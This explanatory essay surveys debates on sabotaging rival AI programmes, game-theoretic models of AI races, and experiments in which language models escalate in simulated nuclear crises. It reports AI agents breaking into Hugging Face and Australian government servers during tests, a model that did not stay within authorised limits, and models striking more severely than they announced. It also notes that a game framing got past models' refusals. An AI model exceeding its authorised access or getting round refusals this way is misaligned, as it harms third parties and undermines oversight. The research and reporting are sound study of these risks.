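The Stuxnet computer worm is the best-known example of sabotage by software. It damaged centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium, but Abecassis reports that it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He expects attacks on AI to have similar limits. Companies watch training runs closely and save their progress, so they could go back to a copy made before the sabotage. Different companies use different hardware in different places, and the owners of a data centre could switch it off before an attack spread to every machine.

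Destroying chips might also achieve less than expected. A country whose stock of AI chips doubles every year will receive as many in the coming year as it has now. If the chips keep arriving and it has somewhere to install them, it will recover from the loss of half its stock in about seven months, and from the loss of all of it in only a year. An attack on chip factories could cause a much longer delay, but most of these factories are in Taiwan and supply much of the world.

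Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could train models across many scattered sites or build hardened data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such protection would be slow and expensive, leaving developers less to spend on AI. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that governments that value stability might agree to keep their chips in a few large, visible sites.

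Abecassis has seen players sabotage each other's AI in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Their attacks, sometimes including missile strikes, slowed development but never stopped it. He admits this is a small sample, and players in an exercise can only do as much damage as its organisers allow.

If sabotage only delays a programme, the developer can try again. If each attempt has a 58 per cent chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 93 per cent of the time. The saboteur has to stop every attempt, and it risks war each time.

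A delay may still be enough for the saboteur. China would have little to fear from American superintelligence if its own AI were almost as good. Seven months is about the average American lead since 2023, so losing half its chips could erase the United States' lead. The reader who defended MAIM counted stealing a rival's model as sabotage, since it also closes the gap. Stealing a model would be much easier for China than destroying half of America's AI chips. If Michael Mazarr of RAND is right about the limits of conventional attacks, China probably couldn't destroy that many without nuclear weapons.

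*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that heavily protecting an AI industry is dangerous, because rivals that are about to lose the ability to interfere may attack while they still can. Frelinger and Mueller, who want a more resilient American AI industry, argue that protection can make both sides safer, as it did in the Cold War when nuclear forces could survive an attack. If the country that is behind can tolerate its rival's lead, as they think may be the case, protection reduces tension by making an attack pointless, but if the lead would let the rival dominate it, protection removes its last peaceful hope of catching up.

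### Would there be time to act?

Abecassis finds it plausible that an intelligence recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, the step from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years.

Suppose intelligence agencies need six weeks to recognise a recursion, leaders need two weeks to decide and saboteurs need two more to act. This ten-week response would be fast enough if the recursion took six months, but too slow if it took two. A government that expected a two-month recursion would have to attack on early, uncertain evidence or prepare its sabotage in advance by hiding malicious software in the rival's data centres, which could cause a crisis if the rival found it.

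MAIM faces a different problem if recursive self-improvement takes several years, because rivals may be able to keep up, and there would then be no decisive advantage to fight over. Delaney points out that MAIM requires progress slow enough for China to notice but fast enough to leave China behind.

Abecassis would solve the problem by drawing the red line much earlier. Governments could limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in any one data centre. Both are easier to observe than automated research, and a government that broke the rules would still be years from superintelligence. But everybody would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, treat mutual sabotage as one of four possible futures. They prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt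 AI development altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections could help enforce earlier red lines if a red line at the recursion turned out to be too late. But an earlier line would cover more of the AI industry's ordinary business. The United States would be giving up a large part of its most valuable industry, and China would have to convince it that this loss was better than the risk of sabotage.

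### What if the developer hits back?

Fear of retaliation may deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI.

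In the table, such a promise might raise the risk that a covert cyberattack leads to war from 1 to 5 per cent. The saboteur's expected loss from war would then be 25, more than the 20 it could expect to save, so it would do nothing. But the promise would be hard to believe, because a president might well decide against starting a nuclear war over a damaged data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American nuclear threat as evidence that vague red lines deter cyberattacks. If that threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

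Proponents of MAIM mainly reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. A developer that expects somebody to wreck its project has less reason to start, even if it will never learn who did it. Secrecy also makes a war less likely, since the victim may not know whom to blame. But the proponents also want early sabotage to work as a warning, and an anonymous attack makes a poor warning because the victim might blame an accident, a disgruntled employee or the wrong country.

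The victim's response will also depend on whether it thinks the saboteur had a right to act. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja describe a bid for superintelligence the same way, and consider sabotage self-defence. At present, almost everybody regards training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

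### How likely is it that sabotage will hold back the race?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims in his essay for IAPS. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which he gives a 70 per cent chance. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

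The result is sensitive to small changes in the figures. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney says, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

His case for American restraint is that voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But a president might not want to look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing again, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

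The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the second seems high. Setting American AI back six months would take far more than the cyberattacks that China and the United States already carry out against each other. On the estimate above, it would mean destroying almost half of America's AI chips or stopping their supply. No nuclear power has attacked another's homeland on that scale.

MAIM could buy years to learn how to control superintelligence if it worked, but it could lead to nuclear war if it failed. Delaney shows that people who weigh these outcomes differently should want opposite policies. Those who favour MAIM might leave American data centres open to spies and sabotage, and help Chinese leaders see the dangers of a race. Those who prefer that the United States win should protect the data centres and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Both groups have reason to fund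 better ways of verifying an agreement.

### How the idea entered the policy debate

In December 2025, The Dispatch described a debate with proposals ranging from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military action to stop anyone from building it. Most writers on MAIM had imagined a Chinese attack on a leading American project. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by former White House official Jacob Stokes, instead considered what the United States should do if China were about to build AGI first.

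Stokes thought China might reach AGI through a "surprise technological breakthrough". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his advice that the United States should then try to sabotage the Chinese systems, "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". He wrote that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In the passage the article quotes, he calls bombing the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, although the headline makes it sound like his main proposal.

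For now, he recommended planning. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to study how they might disrupt a Chinese project, and the government to work out what intelligence would justify each step. Deciding this in advance could keep a president from acting on a rumour during a crisis. He also noted that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Iran has already attacked Amazon data centres with missiles, according to TechRadar. But hitting some buildings is much easier than stopping a national AI programme, and China could retaliate far more heavily than Iran.

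China's state-run Global Times reacted angrily. Its commentary *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's close ties to the American government and suggested that the ideas might become official policy. It also warned that no country's computers, chip factories or power grids would be safe if others could declare them a strategic threat.

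The commentary treated the report as a sign of American hostility, and nothing in it suggested that China should slow down its AI, though one commentary can't show what Chinese leaders think. A Chinese official who read about plans to bomb data centres, with no matching offer to limit American AI, might reasonably decide to build China's next data centre underground.

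## Does a disaster that would hit both sides hold them back?

A government that can't stop its rival's AI project may try to finish its own first. If it cuts safety work to get there, it could release a system that nobody can control, which would be as disastrous for itself as for its rival. Both governments therefore have a reason to be careful, but in a May draft, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference to how careful they are.

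### How the disaster drops out

In Tan's model, two sides race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the winner gets a prize worth V while the loser gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each side loses D. The side that deploys first can therefore expect

π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the other side can expect

−(1 − π) × D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Going first is therefore better than coming second whenever V is greater than I / π, no matter how large D is.

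Deploying is worth the risk in itself only if the first line is above zero, which requires V to be more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 100, the two thresholds are 2 and 102. With a prize worth 50, the expected payoff is −26 for deploying and −50 for coming second. Each side would rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". If D were 1,000, the region would stretch from 2 to 1,002.

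Two steps in the draft's algebra are wrong, but the conclusion still holds. The proof that the region exists ends with a condition on V, which appears in neither threshold. When the loser gets nothing, the region exists whenever a disaster is possible and D is positive. The draft also subtracts the upper threshold from the lower one and states that the result rises with D. That result falls with D, but the width of the region, which is the upper threshold minus the lower one, does rise.

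Tan assumes that more time for research makes the system safer. If seven more months halved the risk of disaster, raising π to 0.75, the upper threshold would fall from 102 to about 35, and a prize of 50 would be worth the risk. But in Tan's model neither side waits that long, because each expects the other to deploy in the meantime.

### What if the rival might wait too?

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. A side that waits then avoids none of the danger. Tan doesn't work out what happens if the rival might also hold back, but the same payoffs give an answer. If the rival deploys with probability r when the first side waits, waiting has an expected loss of r × (1 − π) × D. Deploying is better only if V is more than

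(I + (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D) / π.

The table gives this threshold for two sizes of disaster, with π and I as before.

| Chance that the rival deploys (r) | Threshold if D is 100 | Threshold if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 3 | 12 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |

The size of the disaster doesn't matter in the top row, but in every other row a worse disaster gives a government more reason to wait. If the prize is worth 50 and D is 100, a government should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 52 per cent likely to deploy. If D is 1,000, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

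Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. The draft's formula for a nuclear strike is the same as the one for the bottom row, because it assumes that a country that doesn't attack will be safe. The contrast therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Those expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each side expects the other to wait, it gets 0 by waiting and −26 by deploying, so both wait. If each expects the other to deploy, both rush to deploy. The two countries with exposed missiles were in the same position.

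The disaster also matters if the rival is certain to deploy but would do so later and more safely. Suppose the rival needs seven more months and uses them to cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 25 per cent. Deploying today then makes sense for the leader only if the prize is worth more than 52. The leader could also spend most of those months on its own safety research and still deploy first. Tan accepts that a leader has time to be careful if it can confirm that its rival is far behind, but expects a sprint once the two are close.

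Fear of domination, by contrast, makes a government more willing to deploy. In Tan's model, the loser gets nothing from the rival's safe system, but a losing government might also lose its independence. If that were a further loss of 20, the threshold in the 90 per cent row would fall from 12 to −6, so the government would deploy to avoid losing even if winning were worthless. At 50 per cent, the threshold would fall only to 42.

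### Racing to keep everyone safe

Some developers say they are racing because a less careful rival would otherwise build powerful AI first. Tan calls the value of preventing this the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the developer's own chance of building a safe system and the rival's. If a developer puts its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, and D is 100, the premium is 10. This exceeds the cost of deploying, so if the rival is sure to deploy, the developer should go first even if it doesn't want the prize. If D were 1,000, the premium would be 100, so those who fear a disaster most may have the strongest reason to race.

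Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have each presented their own company's work as a safeguard against worse alternatives. Any one of them might be right, but two rivals can't each be safer than the other. If each rival believes it has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster when the real chance is 40 per cent for both, whichever wins will have a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

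The premium is also a weaker reason to go first if the rival might hold back. With D at 100, a developer that cared only about preventing disaster would not go first unless it thought its rival was more than 85 per cent likely to deploy, because going first creates a danger that might not have arisen otherwise.

### Models in which fear of disaster helps

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, much as the countries with hidden capabilities did in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Enmity again measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster.

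In this model, a worse disaster makes the race safer because it lowers enmity. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which range from 0 to 1, and each values its own success at 10 and its rival's at 0. If both also value a disaster at 0, enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If they value it at −10, enmity is 0.5 and the chance falls to 42 per cent. At −90, the chance is about 10 per cent. The trailing team stops cutting back on safety once the extra danger outweighs the benefit of winning, which allows the leader to be more careful too. In Tan's model, by contrast, a team that drops out leaves the danger unchanged.

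Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. With enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. They suggested encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a conclusion closer to the common intuition about shared disasters. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

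Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2. If only one country accelerates, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 30. The table shows one country's payoffs for two values of c.

| Country's choice | c = 20, rival at normal pace | c = 20, rival accelerates | c = 40, rival at normal pace | c = 40, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 50 | 0 | 50 | −20 |
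| Accelerate | 60 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

When c is 20, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both kept to the normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, a country does better to match its rival, so it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace, but also for both to accelerate. In general, keeping to the normal pace becomes stable once c is greater than (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 30 here.

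Even then, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If c is 40, it should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will too. If c is 300, it needs to be only more than 10 per cent sure. Rivals who trust each other very little can therefore still hold back if the shared danger is large enough.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins. But c cancels out in their model too. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 30 by also accelerating, whether c is 20 or 40. In both models, racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, but the models differ on whether the rival is certain to do so.

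The RAND team also considered a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Suppose c is 20, the countries' payoffs before AGI arrives are the same whatever they do, and each will accelerate for good once it sees the other do so. A country that accelerates first gets 60 on average if AGI arrives in that round, but only 30 if it arrives later, when both are racing. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 50 to each. Restraint is therefore the better choice unless AGI is more than two-thirds likely to arrive in the current round. The threat of retaliation can keep both countries from accelerating even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it weakens as AGI gets closer, and it fails if a country can accelerate without its rival noticing.

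Root is more pessimistic about repeated contact. In his basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. He finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND papers disagree about the value of repeated contact, but both find that shared danger can help.

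### How much danger would be enough?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a disaster has to be before mutual restraint becomes stable. The threshold is 50 per cent if losing control of AI would be as bad as winning the race would be good, 10 per cent if it would be nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

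*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who had written that restraint could work only if the risk of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash pointed out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI think building it is the same as firing the weapon. A country that held back would have no way to retaliate if its rival succeeded in secret. The post shows that how bad it would be to lose affects how much trust restraint requires, but not the level of risk at which restraint becomes stable. If a disaster is 20 per cent likely and nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 56 per cent likely to build. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold falls to 29 per cent.

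Much therefore depends on whether rivals are committed to racing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which makes the suicide-region argument for policymakers, claims that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted that the race had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. They took no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they considered that case unrealistic. They also warned that racing could itself provoke the rival.

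Others question whether winning would be worth much. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think what people call a race with China isn't worth running. In the models above, a smaller prize for coming first makes restraint easier. But a foreign government may conclude from the title of the 2025 American AI plan, *Winning the Race*, that the United States is racing to win.

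### Changing the payoffs

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two measures that would. One is to penalize only the side that deploys an unsafe system. If the damage D is 100, a penalty of 200 would raise the threshold for going first from 2 to 202, the level a planner who counted both sides' losses would choose. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller sums could still discourage recklessness.

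The draft is inconsistent about when the developer would pay the penalty. Under its formula, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under its text, the developer forfeits the money for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the system turns out to be unsafe. A guaranteed penalty of 100 would have the same effect as a 50 per cent chance of losing 200.

The other proposal is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 49.5 per cent of it to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A government could impose either scheme on companies under its authority, but nobody could impose one on the United States and China.

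### What the pauses of 2026 tell us

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident that people survive, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules of this kind. The model's result is different if the rival might wait. With r at 90 per cent and D at 100, an accident that lowers everyone's estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the threshold for deploying from 12 to 34. The threshold rises further if each side expects the accident to have frightened the other.

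In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training again after further incidents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

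These companies stopped without waiting for their rivals to do the same. While OpenAI held back its model, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Tan's model implies that OpenAI would have carried on if it had believed that a few weeks' delay would give a competitor permanent control of the world.

But a company can pause for a few weeks without expecting to lose everything. Much of the damage from a hacking incident also falls on the company responsible, through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, which is close to the private penalty Tan recommends. We therefore can't infer much from these pauses about what a developer would do if it had a decisive system and a rival close behind. Anthropic's own policy is one reason to doubt that a developer would pause then. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it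 lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of AI development. The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. We can't infer from such calls which game the companies are playing, because even in a prisoner's dilemma everyone would prefer joint restraint to a race. We would learn more if a company held back a system that could put it far ahead, with no rule forcing it to, because it trusted the others to do the same.

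The companies' restraint may also do little to reassure foreign governments. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chinese leaders who believed him would put r close to 100 per cent, and at that level even fear of a very large disaster gives them little reason to wait.

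## Do AI systems escalate when they advise or decide?

In the models and cases described so far, people made the threats and took the risks. Officials now also ask AI systems to summarise intelligence and suggest responses. Researchers have begun testing how these systems behave in a crisis, mostly using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary nations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that arms races soon developed even when the game began without a conflict, and that all five models tested showed some escalation although they had peaceful alternatives. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful moves were still more common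 than hostile ones and that violent or nuclear moves were rare. It adds that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which nuclear weapons were not an option. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. Without a human comparison, an experiment can show that a model escalates, but not that it escalates more than an official would.

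### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then acted at the same time. Their actions could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead in territory won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline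 won.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne counts all 20 as nuclear use, which may overstate it, because two of the higher steps are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the game imitated human error by sometimes making a nuclear move more severe than the player intended. The detailed results show that GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a series of smaller strikes in the other, although a few passages in the paper say it chose all-out war.

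Models that backed off used less force, but no model ever made a concession. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, beginning with symbolic gestures. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves.

Threats seldom seemed to work. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival took a milder action on the next turn 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with about the same success. To know whether the threats had any effect, one would have to compare the 27 per cent with how often rivals took a milder action without being threatened. Rivals took a milder action less often after a move at or above the level of a nuclear strike than after these threats, though Payne gives the figure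 as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude reliably kept to its announcements when it took milder actions, but when its actions were of middling severity, they went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Claude threatened less than it intended to do, which is the opposite of bluffing. This helped it surprise its rivals but couldn't deter them, because they didn't expect the attack.

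Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of nuclear strikes in only one game out of six, counting its game against itself twice. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in all of them. In one of these games, a dispute over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and had little to lose within the game, like a leader gambling for resurrection. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

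GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made these attacks harder to predict. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but it still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out war.

### How far did the rules decide the outcome?

Payne's game leaves out the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. A concession therefore only loses ground, which may partly explain why no model made one.

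Payne's game also gives a losing side little reason to fear nuclear war. Nuclear combat in the game wears down both sides' forces, but a side that is about to lose anyway loses nothing more by risking it. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, a side that would lose no more from a disaster than from conceding should accept any risk rather than concede.

The wording of the scenarios may have mattered too. One scenario with a deadline said that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also became more aggressive in the mineral dispute, where the only stated risk was economic and technological decline, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

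The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain their behavior. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained when there was no deadline, even though this made it lose, and only Gemini ever chose all-out war.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler game to show how strongly a prompt can influence a model. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on its final move against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. Each model played 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. Five of the nine recommended a nuclear strike in most runs in every situation and language, even when the country was certain to win without one.

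In that last situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the figure to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 per cent. None of these changes affected what a launch would achieve. Touchent had presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so a safeguard that works on a direct question may fail when the question is presented as a game.

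*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a contrary result. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force, nearly all of them threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often.

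GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Beat a rival over up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Beat a rival within 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
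| Touchent | Make a final move, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not quite comparable. Payne's count includes the most severe threats, and a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that used them on 2 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in a third of 20-turn games. But game length can't explain why GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline, since those games were shorter. So no single figure can measure how warlike a model is. If a prompt can make a model more aggressive, a different prompt may restrain it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to control escalation.

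A model can give different answers to the same question. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Even a fairly consistent model could produce a figure this low, because one that gave its usual answer 84 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. But an official who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was the usual one.

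### What do the experiments say about governments?

These games are better evidence of how models behave than of how governments would. In each game the model chose its moves alone, without allies to consult or generals who could object. No real lives were at stake, and the model may have treated the crisis as an exercise. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that newer models may behave differently from the ones in the experiment.

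A government would also choose its own system and instructions. A cautious government could reject a model that kept recommending nuclear threats, but one that wanted to look tough might prefer it. The experiments are most useful as a reason to test a model under the conditions in which officials will use it, including deadlines and the prospect of defeat.

AI could also influence a decision without recommending anything. Seven of the eight AI models in the study by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. The study doesn't show whether that reflects North Korea's real situation or a bias in the AI models. But if they are biased, an American analyst who asked one to predict North Korea's next move would be too fearful of an attack. In the models of mutual fear, exaggerated fear alone can make a government strike first.

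None of these experiments compares officials who have an AI adviser with officials who don't. That comparison would give much better evidence about whether AI makes war more likely.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated within the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

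Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* retells CNN's account of how the report was produced. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

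The military planned for armed personnel to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the operation went ahead until officials found out that AI had generated the claim.

All of this rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Hindustan Times said that neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, had issued a statement. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Outsiders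 therefore can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made, or how close the Americans came to boarding.

The claim about war is also one source's opinion. China might have answered a boarding with protests or sanctions. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but did not go to war. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of another war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had fired a shot.

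AI may make such mistakes more common because it lets analysts check far more ships. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries weapons parts, and a chatbot flags 99 per cent of those ships but also one innocent ship in 1,000. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged ships will be carrying weapons parts. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags a ship, the chance that it is carrying them rises to about 99 per cent. But if the second step only rewrites the first chatbot's answer in the official format, the chance is still about 9 per cent, and an officer who takes the finished report as confirmation will be far too confident.

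In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Sam Biddle (2026) of The Intercept says he thinks the case deserves more attention than it got. He complains that the industry worries about rogue AI while a chatbot under direct human supervision almost misled the United States into a war. The supervision did work, since somebody stopped the operation, but it worked late, and there may be more reports like this one. In January the Pentagon published a strategy to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models. Experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what these tools produce.

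### When an AI agent breaks in uninvited

The analyst's chatbot only gave a wrong answer, but an AI agent can also act wrongly on its own. Agents under test broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had also hacked into Australian government servers. In an opinion piece for The Straits Times, *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the Australian incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision.

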